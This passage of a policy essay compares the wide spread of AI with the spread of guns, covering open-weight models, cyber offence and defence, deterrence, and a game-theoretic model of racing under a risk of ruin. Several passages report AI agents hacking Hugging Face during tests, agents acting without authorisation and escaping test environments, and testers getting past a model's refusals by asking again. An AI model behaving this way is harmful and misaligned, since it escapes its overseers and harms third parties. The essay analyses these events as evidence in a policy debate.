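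Wroe's main objection is that nobody has shown that such a world would settle into a stable balance. Cold War strategists spent whole careers looking for one between two nuclear powers. Even if one exists for billions of people with AI, he thinks they might have to go through a period of cyberattacks and other damage to reach it, and that the damage might be permanent. He wants elected governments to regulate AI, and denies that the only alternative to open access is control by a government and one or two companies.

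Wroe distinguishes bugs from misuse when he discusses open weights. Thousands of volunteers find bugs in open software, but a user who downloads a model to attack somebody will remove its safeguards, and no volunteer can restore them in that copy. He adds, in the text that Open Forum reprinted, that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from the balance-of-power strategy, and asks how reliable that strategy can be if its most dangerous case needs an exemption.

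A gun-rights writer answered the next day in *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere* (Knighton, 2026), which is mostly abuse but contains a fair point. Figures for gun deaths combine suicides, murders, accidents and justified shootings. Most American gun deaths are suicides, which don't show whether armed citizens deter criminals. The figures also leave out attacks that a gun prevented, and Knighton says that Americans use guns in self-defence between 500,000 and a couple of million times a year.

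Those numbers are unreliable because they come from surveys about a rare event. The United States has roughly 260 million adults. If one respondent in a hundred wrongly reports having used a gun in self-defence, through faulty memory or a wish to impress, the survey will produce 2.6 million defensive uses that never happened. The federal crime survey counts defensive uses only among people who first report being victims, and its estimates are usually below 100,000 a year. Knighton's objection to the death figures still holds, but the better way to address it is to look at how overall crime changed when more people carried guns.

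The stronger gun-rights case appeared before Wroe's piece, in *OSD 384*, an issue of Open Source Defense's newsletter on gun rights and technology. It accepts that AI is dangerous but denies that the government should therefore regulate it. It reads the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, as a bet that spreading a dangerous technology widely will do more good than harm. Its precedent is the internet, which grew up with very little regulation and which it credits with tens of trillions of dollars in benefits.

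This addresses the weakest part of Wroe's argument. He trusts accountable governments to regulate judiciously, but many gun owners have guns partly as protection against a government that stops being accountable. Crime statistics cannot measure the value of that protection, since it would matter only in a rare disaster. But Zuckerberg himself says the state will have more computing power and sometimes better models than its citizens, so it is unclear how much protection a household's AI would provide.

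### What happened when more Americans carried guns

The claim that armed citizens make a place safer is easier to test with guns than with AI, because American states have changed their gun laws at different times. At the start of the 1980s, only five states gave people the right to carry a concealed handgun, according to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Most of the others later adopted *shall-issue* laws, under which officials must give a permit to anyone who meets basic conditions. Many have since stopped requiring a permit. If the equaliser argument is right, violent crime should have fallen in these states compared with the rest, because robbers could no longer tell who was armed.

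The economists John Lott and David Mustard reported exactly that in a 1997 article, *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*. They used yearly data from all American counties between 1977 and 1992, in a model that was roughly

$$\ln C_{it} = \beta L_{it} + a_i + b_t + (\text{controls}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $C_{it}$ is the crime rate in county $i$ in year $t$, and $L_{it}$ is 1 if the state had a right-to-carry law that year and 0 if not. The term $a_i$ allows for lasting differences between counties and $b_t$ for national trends, so $\beta$ measures how crime changed in counties with a new law compared with the others. Murders fell by about 7.7 percent, rapes by 5 percent and aggravated assaults by 7 percent. Property crime rose by nearly 3 percent, which Lott and Mustard explained as criminals switching to crimes in which they would not meet the victim.

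The method can mislead if something else changed in one group of states and not in the other. In the late 1980s crack cocaine drove up murder in large cities, many of them in states without the new laws. The laws would then appear to have reduced murder even if they had no effect.

In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the American government on scientific questions, reviewed the research in *Firearms and Violence*. It ran the model again and found that the results depended heavily on which years and control variables it included, and that an apparent fall in crime sometimes became a rise. The committee concluded that the evidence could not show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought Lott's finding on murder held up.

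John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber tried a different design in 2019. For each state that adopted a law, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of states without such laws whose crime had followed nearly the same path beforehand. The estimated effect in year $t$ is

$$Y_t - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$$

where $Y_t$ is the state's own crime rate and the $w_j$ are the weights on the comparison states. Suppose violent crime in the mix falls from 600 to 400 per 100,000 people over ten years, while in the state it falls from 600 to 456. Crime has dropped a lot in both, which would please the state's governor, but the state ends up 14 percent above where the comparison suggests it would have been.

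The three researchers found something close to this. According to The Nation's *Actually, Guns Do Kill People*, violent crime ten years after a right-to-carry law was 13 to 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The researchers had data up to 2014 and 33 states that adopted laws between 1981 and 2007, far more than Lott and Mustard had. Their estimate still depends on how well the mix of other states approximates what would have happened without the law a decade later.

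RAND's assessment of shall-issue laws changed over the same years. In April 2020, *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* rated the evidence that these laws raise violent crime as "limited" and the evidence on homicide as inconclusive. By 2023, according to *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows*, RAND had given its highest rating, "supportive", to the finding that these laws increase firearm violence. RAND (2026) completed the series in January with an edition covering 207 studies of gun policy, up from 67 in the first. We Are The Mighty, a website for American military readers, reports that RAND rates the evidence as supportive for total homicides, firearm homicides and violent crime.

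Rosanna Smart, who helps to lead the project, told Governing that the top rating means a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings. GunAudit's blog post *On RAND’s Recent Report* (2023) disputes that consistency. It counts 12 studies of carry laws and homicide in the 2023 edition and says that only three found a significant increase, while the other nine found no significant effect either way. Counting significant results is a crude method, since small studies can each miss an effect that would show up if they were pooled. But the objection is reasonable, and it leaves the size of any rise in homicide uncertain.

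It does not help the equaliser argument, however, because by the blog's own count none of the 12 studies found a significant fall in crime. The 2018 study that the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, publicised in *Surprise* (2018) does not help either, because it found no link between carry laws and violent crime. If armed citizens were good at deterring criminals, researchers should be finding less crime, but few have recently.

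The more useful research is on how extra guns lead to extra crime. The National Criminal Justice Association summarises a study of 47 big cities from 1979 to 2019 by Donohue, two Stanford colleagues and Philip Cook of Duke University. After shall-issue laws, violent gun crime rose by 29 percent, gun thefts rose by 35 percent, and the rate at which police solved violent crimes fell by 13 percent. The researchers attributed about two-thirds of the increase in gun crime to the stolen guns and weaker policing, so shootings by permit holders explain only a minority of it.

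The newest study, Parker's *Jumping the Gun* (2026), examines laws that abolish the permit. Parker, who also describes the study in *Guns in Public*, compared police agencies in eleven states that did this between 2015 and 2019 with agencies in states that did not. She used a stacked event study, which compares each state's change in the months around its new law with the change in places without one, then averages the results across states. Violent crime rose by about 7 percent in the first year. Assaults with guns rose by 12 percent, while assaults with other weapons did not change significantly, which makes a general crime wave an unlikely explanation. The rise began after the laws passed but before they took effect, presumably because gun owners did not wait. Parker notes that these were mostly less urban states and that one year of data is weak evidence about the long run.

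Americans who carry guns may be safer individually, and some have certainly saved their own lives, but the studies measure the effect on everybody. They also measure a small change in a country that already has more guns than people and has police to arrest those who misuse them. We therefore cannot predict from them what would happen if a weapon spread to a population with neither guns nor police.

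Only some of the problems with guns would carry over to AI. A quarrel in a car park can turn into a shooting because a pistol is within reach, and it is hard to see an equivalent with a language model. Nor would anyone need to steal a model with open weights, since they could download it. Policing offers a closer parallel. Parker found that arrests for weapons offences fell by more than 20 percent, partly because officers could no longer easily tell who was carrying a gun illegally. Investigators would have a similar problem finding one dangerous user among millions who had lawfully downloaded the same model.

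### When both sides get better tools

Guns are also only one technology, and the effect of arming everyone depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how easy a technology makes attack compared with defence. This balance varies even among guns, since Overton's fifty guns favoured attack and Marsh's wall guns favoured defence.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the balance between attack and defence can shift as both sides invest more, although people usually treat it as a fixed property of a weapon. They suggested that growing investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A few soldiers cannot guard a long border, so a small army can get through the gaps, and doubling both armies lets the attacker send more soldiers through. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole line, the gaps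 close. Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the same reasoning to missile defence and to flaws in software.

Software is easy to model. Suppose a program has ten flaws that an intruder could use. Attackers find each flaw with probability $p$, and defenders independently find each with probability $q$ and repair it. The expected number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders have missed is

$$10\,p(1-q).$$

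Suppose both sides use the same AI, so that $p = q$, and the AI gets better. The last column is for the case where defenders repair only four-fifths of the flaws they find, because repairs often go uninstalled.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
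| 90% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.0 |

Better AI makes the program less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it makes the program safer. Zuckerberg and Wroe could therefore both be right about different years. Zuckerberg looks forward to a time when AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Wroe worries about the middle of the table. The last column shows that even perfect AI leaves two flaws open if defenders are slow to install repairs. A hospital with old computers and no technical staff stays exposed however good the publicly available models are.

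In the model, the outcome also depends heavily on who gets the better AI first. If attackers find 90 percent of flaws and defenders find 50 percent, attackers have 4.5 usable flaws. If the rates are reversed, they have 0.5. Zuckerberg seems to accept this, since he proposes that companies give the government new models before training is complete so that it can repair critical systems. This unequal access would give defenders a head start.

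Maxwell Tabarrok's 2023 essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* takes a more relaxed view. Weapons have changed greatly over the past several centuries, yet the share of people who die in wars has risen and fallen without a clear trend. Tabarrok thinks this is because attackers and defenders are much the same people with access to the same inventions, so each improvement helps both.

This is a good reason to doubt claims that a new technology will obviously ruin defence permanently. But averages over centuries can hide very bad decades. The balance among Māori tribes may have ended up close to where it began, but only after the Musket Wars had killed perhaps a fifth of the population. The argument also relies on both sides getting the invention at about the same time, and Ngāpuhi's enemies got muskets later than Ngāpuhi did.

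The best-known cyberattack of 2026 gives some support to each side of the dispute over open weights. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. Zuckerberg points out that companies handling such incidents have used open models to repair the holes. The letter's signatories had warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and the attacking agents belonged to a company that sells mostly closed models. However, access to open models helped the defenders with repairs but didn't prevent the break-in. One incident also cannot show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more across millions of systems.

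### Deterring someone nobody can identify

The good guy with a gun is supposed to protect people in two ways, by shooting back and by making criminals afraid to start. The fear depends on the criminal expecting somebody to find him. Let $g$ be what an attacker gains from a successful attack, $s$ the chance of success, $c$ the cost of being punished and $a$ the chance that anyone identifies and punishes him. A calculating attacker goes ahead if

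$$s\,g > a\,c.$$

An attacker who would gain 10 from an attack that works half the time, and lose 40 if punished, holds back only if the chance of punishment, $a$, is at least one in eight. Arming more victims raises the loss from punishment, $c$, and may lower the attack's chance of success, $s$, but if $a$ is close to zero, the size of $c$ hardly matters.

A man who draws a pistol in a saloon is standing in front of everyone he threatens, so $a$ is nearly 1. Someone who attacks through a computer network may be on another continent, using other people's machines. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It took that long even though the agents were not trying to hide from OpenAI and the company had complete records. A criminal with a modified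 copy of an open model would have taken more care to hide, and the letter's signatories admit that such copies are hard to trace.

Hackers usually want money, which gives the police something to follow and limits how much damage the hackers want to do. Neither protection applies when someone releases a disease. That person may be hundreds of miles away before anyone is ill, and the first doctors to see cases may mistake them for a natural outbreak. Owning a pathogen would not help the victims, because releasing it would not cure them and would probably infect their neighbours. Someone must also aim and fire a pistol for each shot, whereas a contagious disease spreads without further effort.

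In a statement on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this the centre of his disagreement with the letter. He denied ever wanting to ban open-weight models and called the harmless ones a public good, but he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years, as the American vaccine programme for COVID-19 showed. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question with evidence.

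Rough arithmetic shows why the size of each attack matters. Suppose one person in ten million, or 830 of the world's 8.3 billion people, would like to kill as many people as possible. With pistols they could commit 830 terrible crimes, and armed bystanders might stop some of them early. Suppose instead that AI gave each of them one chance in a thousand every year of starting a pandemic. The world should then expect about four pandemics every five years, however good everyone else's intentions were. Both probabilities are invented, and the second might be far too high, but anyone who favors arming everyone has to assume that their product is tiny.

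Zuckerberg gives a reason to think that spreading AI widely is safe. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely caused a serious problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. This is evidence, but it comes from a period when making a dangerous pathogen took years of training, and most people with that training did not want to make one. If AI supplies the skill, the record is a weaker guide to the future.

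His remedies are sensible. He wants governments to control the physical materials, speed up the approval of new treatments and respond if harmful examples appear, and he wants companies to keep reducing the risk within their models. None of these measures relies on good actors using the same tool to check bad ones. Wroe's complaint about the exemption therefore seems fair, although Zuckerberg could reply that every threat needs its own defence. Waiting for harmful examples also works much better for pistols than for something that could kill millions the first time it is used.

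### Equal users and a powerful supplier

The promise of equality has better support than the promise of safety, at least within a single kind of work. In the study of management consultants, AI raised the scores of the weakest much more than those of the strongest. But this comparison between users leaves out whoever supplies the tool.

Suppose a small law office can do 20 units of work a month and a large firm can do 100. A new AI model adds 50 units to the small office's output and 20 to the large firm's, so the large firm's advantage falls from five to one to less than two to one. The company that makes the model keeps a better version for itself, which can do 400 units. The two law firms are now more equal, but both depend on a company that has more than twice their combined capacity and can raise the price or cut them off.

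Open Source Defense complains that open access to Anthropic's Fable model disappeared for 20 days in 2026, and blames the leading companies for letting the government interfere with their models. The risk of losing access is the best argument for open weights, since nobody can withdraw a published model, any more than Colt could take back a revolver. The letter's signatories frame the argument as keeping customers from being locked in to one provider.

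Even a published model needs computers to run on, and those are unevenly spread. In his essay, Zuckerberg imagines an AI system that improves itself until it gets 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Such a system would need only about 1 percent of the world's computing power to outweigh the other 99 percent, so spreading ordinary models to billions of people would not balance it. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to what their users want. The balance would then depend on a few companies keeping pace with one another and honoring that commitment, rather than on billions of individuals.

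Zuckerberg says that he should not be the only person to decide how such systems reach the public, and Meta is giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. He also acknowledges that he, as founder, controls the company.

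## Which parts of the argument hold for AI

Zuckerberg's plan for keeping a few companies in balance assumes that each must keep building, because any company that stopped would be at the mercy of the others. This claim of compelled adoption needs the same four premises for AI as it did for guns: adopters gain a large advantage, their rivals can get the technology, going without it is worse than having it, and nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back.

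The pressure to keep up with rivals may differ between a hospital or an army using a finished model and a company like OpenAI trying to build a more capable one. It could be mild for the hospital and severe for OpenAI. Most of the political argument is about companies like OpenAI.

### What a lead is worth

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on technology races contrasts atomic bombs with stealth bombers. When only the United States had the atomic bomb, its enemies were stuck with ordinary explosives, because nobody can build a slightly worse atomic bomb. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly easier to detect. Alexander thinks AI is usually like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can steal the better kind to catch up.

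He wrote before GPT-5 came out, and a two-year gap now looks large. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147 about two years later. That 21-point gain is more than twice the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released less than nine months apart.

A small difference in skill can also produce a large difference in results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. If every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete the attack in about 72 percent of its attempts ($0.99^{32}$), while a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would complete it in about 19 percent.

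These success rates are invented, but testers have found gaps of that size. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3, then China's leading model, scored 32.2 percent on hacking in a British and American assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Progress has also been quick. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI announced in December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack in just over five hours, on a network that had taken five months to build. The network had no human defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into. Still, a lead of a few months in hacking probably gives a large advantage to an attacker, or to a defender who uses it to repair systems first.

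For armies and economies as a whole, the benefits come more slowly. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, classed AI as an "enabler" like electricity or the combustion engine. If armies can use much the same AI as civilian businesses, he expected it to spread quickly and first movers to gain little. If the important military uses need secret research, or if only the richest can afford the computing power, early adopters would gain more. He was writing about narrow systems, such as those that play the board game Go. Today's general models spread quickly, as in his first case, but are expensive to train, as in his second.

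Horowitz also warned that the inventor of a technology can lose to someone who uses it better. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first imagined its planes as spotters for battleships, while the Japanese and American navies turned the ship into a mobile airfield. Scharre similarly says in his interview with Rodriguez that getting a technology first, or even having the best version, matters less than working out what to do with it, which is why he uses the phrase "adoption competition".

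The comparison with electricity is less reassuring than Alexander suggests. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre gives figures for the industrial revolution as a whole. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialised late. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. These figures overstate the harm from slow adoption, because conquest also damaged manufacturing in places such as India. But a country that ignored AI for decades would very likely end up much weaker than one that adopted it. That is a good reason to adopt AI in time, but it gives little reason to think that any country has to be first.

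Alexander allows one exception. If an AI system could improve itself, and each improvement made the next one faster, a country six months ahead might suddenly have technology centuries ahead of its rivals. He doubts this will happen, because computing power limits progress. AI systems already do some of the research at the leading companies, so the possibility is less remote than when he wrote. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, also treat self-improvement as the one real case for a lasting lead. They expect returns to diminish because chips, factories and electricity limit the pace, and they think a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

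They add that a lead ends the contest only if the leader uses it to cripple the other side permanently, by conquest or by threatening to destroy it. A politician who promises to "win" the AI race may not mean that. In the same scenario, Alexander worries that a developer whose system changed overnight would have had no chance to test the versions in between, and so would have little reason to expect the final one to obey. A lead would therefore be worth most when the leader is least likely to remain in charge.

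### Cheap copies and scarce chips

The premise that rivals can get the technology holds very well for open models, because anyone can copy their published weights for almost nothing. But the most capable models are mostly closed. How much a rival loses by relying on open models depends on how far those models lag behind the closed ones, which several researchers have measured.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, it looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of calculations with resampled test results. Requiring a strictly higher score would make the delay six months.

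AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks it matched a model almost seven months older. Open models from 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Barry's October article, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, judged the newer GLM-5.3 on a separate index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture.

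In the latest estimate, from 3 December, Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) took the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
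| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days, or 177 for the best American open model |

The lag is therefore roughly three to seven months. By comparison, Germany needed about three years to answer HMS *Dreadnought*, and the Soviet Union needed four to match the atomic bomb. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, while Epoch AI's estimate of four months was slightly longer than the three it had estimated for 2023 to 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that found lags of five to 22 months, depending on the task. The estimates also depend on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew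 by a day every day because nobody published a better open model. None of the estimates include what companies have built but not released.

Waiting also saves money. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, which did not get as far. The DeepSeek model sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

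Training a new model, unlike copying one, takes thousands of advanced chips. In November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* described tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres, which Chinese developers had been using for computing power. Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases as a result. American companies were also defending themselves better against *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another. The article suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Raschka's figure of 93 days, published soon afterwards, doesn't show such a gap yet, although on the index that Tom's Hardware used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leading Claude model 65.

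Arbel and Tokson think that know-how leaks too quickly for leads to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to spend extra time reasoning before it answered, and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version within four months. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, which means training their own models on its models' outputs, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Several Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

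If the leaders' work does help their rivals advance, the usual argument for racing is weaker, because it assumes that a rival would soon reach the same point whatever the leader did. A developer that held back would also withhold some of the knowledge its followers use, so they would probably slow down too. Nobody knows by how much, and DeepSeek and others have made discoveries of their own.

Arbel and Tokson contrast AI with two technologies whose owners have kept their lead for decades, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The contrast is only partial, because the most capable AI runs on chips that those machines make. A country can learn a new training method from a paper or a hired engineer, but it cannot get a chip factory that way. Chips limit the spread of AI somewhat as uranium enrichment limited the spread of the atomic bomb, except that companies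 sell chips by the million for ordinary purposes.

Some developers also hold back their strongest models, or parts of them. In September OpenAI said it would give GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Moonshot tried something similar with an open model, which is harder because it cannot monitor or withdraw the model after release. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about hacking from the data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, and a version without the precautions scored 90.5. Nobody has checked those results independently. Even with the precautions, the new model did better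 than its predecessor, so the public still got a more capable hacking tool.

Governments have also started to control exports. In October China proposed to restrict overseas transfers of the weights and source code of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would cover models trained on data that matters to national security or the economy, if they have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or rank among the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters had to start registering such transfers immediately, before the rules were final. In recent years Beijing has mostly used its export control list for technologies that other countries depend on it for.

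The draft exempts open technology that is already public and promises easier procedures for other open-source exports. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion parameters, less than three weeks after the announcement, so China has not cut off the supply of open models, though it could. People who rely on open models are in a better position than Native Americans who relied on European gunpowder, because the copies they already have will keep working, but they still depend on others for new models.

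### Having a model and using it well

Before they learned to use their muskets well, Ngāpuhi lost to an enemy that had none. People can likewise have excellent AI and get little from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates invention (developing new methods), innovation (turning them into products) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). He sees a big gap between models and products, so a model's test scores do not show whether anything built on it is useful. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses it (innovation) and the effort to get law firms to adopt the tool (diffusion). According to the review, Narayanan and Kapoor think that most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, and that diffusion is still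 distant.

New models reach people quickly. According to Özcan and colleagues, five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But people can download a model without making good use of it. Someone has to decide what to build with it, check the result and persuade people to use it, which takes time.

These delays reduce the pressure on organisations that merely use AI. A bank is usually not in immediate danger when a competitor buys the newest model, because the competitor will take time to reorganise its work around it. But once the competitor has reorganised, buying the same model will not be enough for the bank to catch up, because the competitor's advantage is in its habits and staff. Adoption-capacity theory makes the same prediction about armies.

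Narayanan and Kapoor also reject technological determinism. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that the effects of a powerful technology come from how people respond to it and are hard to predict from the technology alone. Chatbots that flatter their users have done harm that most observers did not expect, while in their view some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, have not happened. Their caution also applies to the confident claim that everyone will be forced to adopt AI, as happened with muskets in New Zealand.

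### A weapon that may not obey its owner

The third premise, that going without is worse than adopting, is the hardest to carry over from guns to AI. For most users, the alternative to the newest model is an older one, rented or downloaded, which is much better than nothing. An army may be less able to wait. Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, has asked what the United States would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided badly but faster. Scharre compares this with financial markets, where trading programs act in milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene. He thinks armies could enter a similar race for speed and hand over decisions they would have preferred to keep. He also thinks the shift would take decades.

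Work's question points to a large difference between guns and advanced AI. The person holding a gun controls it, but a very capable AI system may pursue something other than what the company or country that built it wants. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes how, during 2026, agents built by several leading American and Chinese developers acted without authorisation, in some cases by breaking out of their test environments. Most of these incidents did limited damage, but more capable systems might do worse.

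In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace uses two analogies to show that people can be in a race without having a good reason to race. In the first, a hall full of chess champions play fiercely when all the prizes are for checkers, so playing chess is a bad strategy for anyone who wants a prize. In the second, cities haul large wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one inside before its enemies do. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities drag theirs in isn't a good enough reason to want the biggest one in the town square. With AI, she adds, we are fairly sure that there are agents of some sort inside, and not at all sure whose side they are on.

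Grace concludes that a company claiming it must race is asking other people to bear very high risks for a prize that may not exist, and that if everyone assumes the other side is bound to race, nobody asks it to stop.

The two-player game from earlier can include her horses. The payoffs are still 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both adopt, and 4 for the adopter and 1 for the other if only one does. But each adoption now has an independent probability $p$ of ruining everyone, in which case both sides get 0 instead.

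| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | $3,\ 3$ | $1-p,\ 4(1-p)$ |
| **A adopts** | $4(1-p),\ 1-p$ | $2(1-p)^2,\ 2(1-p)^2$ |

The square in the last cell is there because both adoptions have to go safely. If B holds back, A does better by adopting when

$$4(1-p) > 3, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac14.$$

If B adopts, A does better by adopting too when

$$2(1-p)^2 > 1-p, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac12.$$

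Below a risk of 1/4, adopting is better whatever the other side does, as in the original game. Above 1/2, holding back is better whatever the other side does, even for a country that watches its rival adopt. Between 1/4 and 1/2, each side does best by matching the other. At $p = 0.3$ the payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.7, 2.8 |
| **A adopts** | 2.8, 0.7 | 0.98, 0.98 |

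If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 2.8 by adopting. If B adopts, A gets 0.98 by adopting and 0.7 by holding back. Two governments that both understood this table would much prefer to hold back together, and neither would gain by adopting alone. They could still end up with 0.98 each if each expected the other to adopt.

To calculate how much trust they need, let $q$ be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth $3q + 0.7(1-q)$ to A, and adopting is worth $2.8q + 0.98(1-q)$, so holding back is better when $q$ is above about 0.58. At a risk of 0.26, A needs to be about 90 percent sure of B, and at a risk of 0.4 only about 17 percent sure. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race creates one, because each country reads the other's spending as a threat and responds to it. They are right to worry in this range of risk, since a speech that lowers each side's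 confidence from 70 percent to 50 percent would make both adopt.

The two sides may also disagree about the risk itself. Suppose A thinks it is 0.1 and B thinks it is 0.4. A adopts whatever B does. B expects this, and estimates its own payoff at 0.72 if it adopts and 0.6 if it holds back. B therefore adopts too, even though it sees a 64 percent chance of ruin if both adopt. One optimist is enough to make a more worried rival adopt, unless that rival puts the risk above 1/2.

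The thresholds depend on how bad ruin is. A score of 0 makes ruin only a little worse than holding back while the rival adopts, and people who mean human extinction by ruin would score it far lower. If ruin gives both sides $-R$, the two thresholds become $1/(4+R)$ and $1/(2+R)$. With $R = 96$, adopting is better whatever the rival does only if the risk is below 1 percent, and holding back is always better above about 1.02 percent.

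Much of the dispute over racing is therefore about $p$ and what each player believes it to be. Hegseth accepts the risks of imperfect alignment because he thinks the risks of moving slowly are greater, which is a claim about these payoffs. He may be right, but the history of guns can't settle the question, because no Ngāpuhi chief had to consider whether his muskets would turn on both tribes. The players also partly control the risk. Testing takes time, so a developer in a hurry is likely to face a higher $p$ than one that isn't.

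### Who could enforce a pause

The fourth premise is that nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back. Without an inspector, rivals need to see what the other side is doing in time to respond, which is partly possible for AI. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre and many chips, which are hard to hide, although outsiders can't tell from the building what the computers are doing. Once a model exists, it is easy to copy or run in secret, so an agreement about training would be easier to check than one about use. With a lag of only months, a government would have to notice cheating much faster than it did with battleships, which took years to build.

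In September 2026, two months after an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not anyone else did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

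The only firm promise here is to let in evaluators, who would be like the inspector in the two-player game but without the power to fine anyone. If the companies think the risk of ruin is low, evaluators will not stop them, because each company still gains by adopting, regardless of what the others do. If they think the risk is in the middle range, evaluators might be enough, since companies that would hold back if the others did mainly need to know what the others are doing. The replies from Altman and Musk suggest that at least some of them see it that way, though agreeing with an essay commits them to little.

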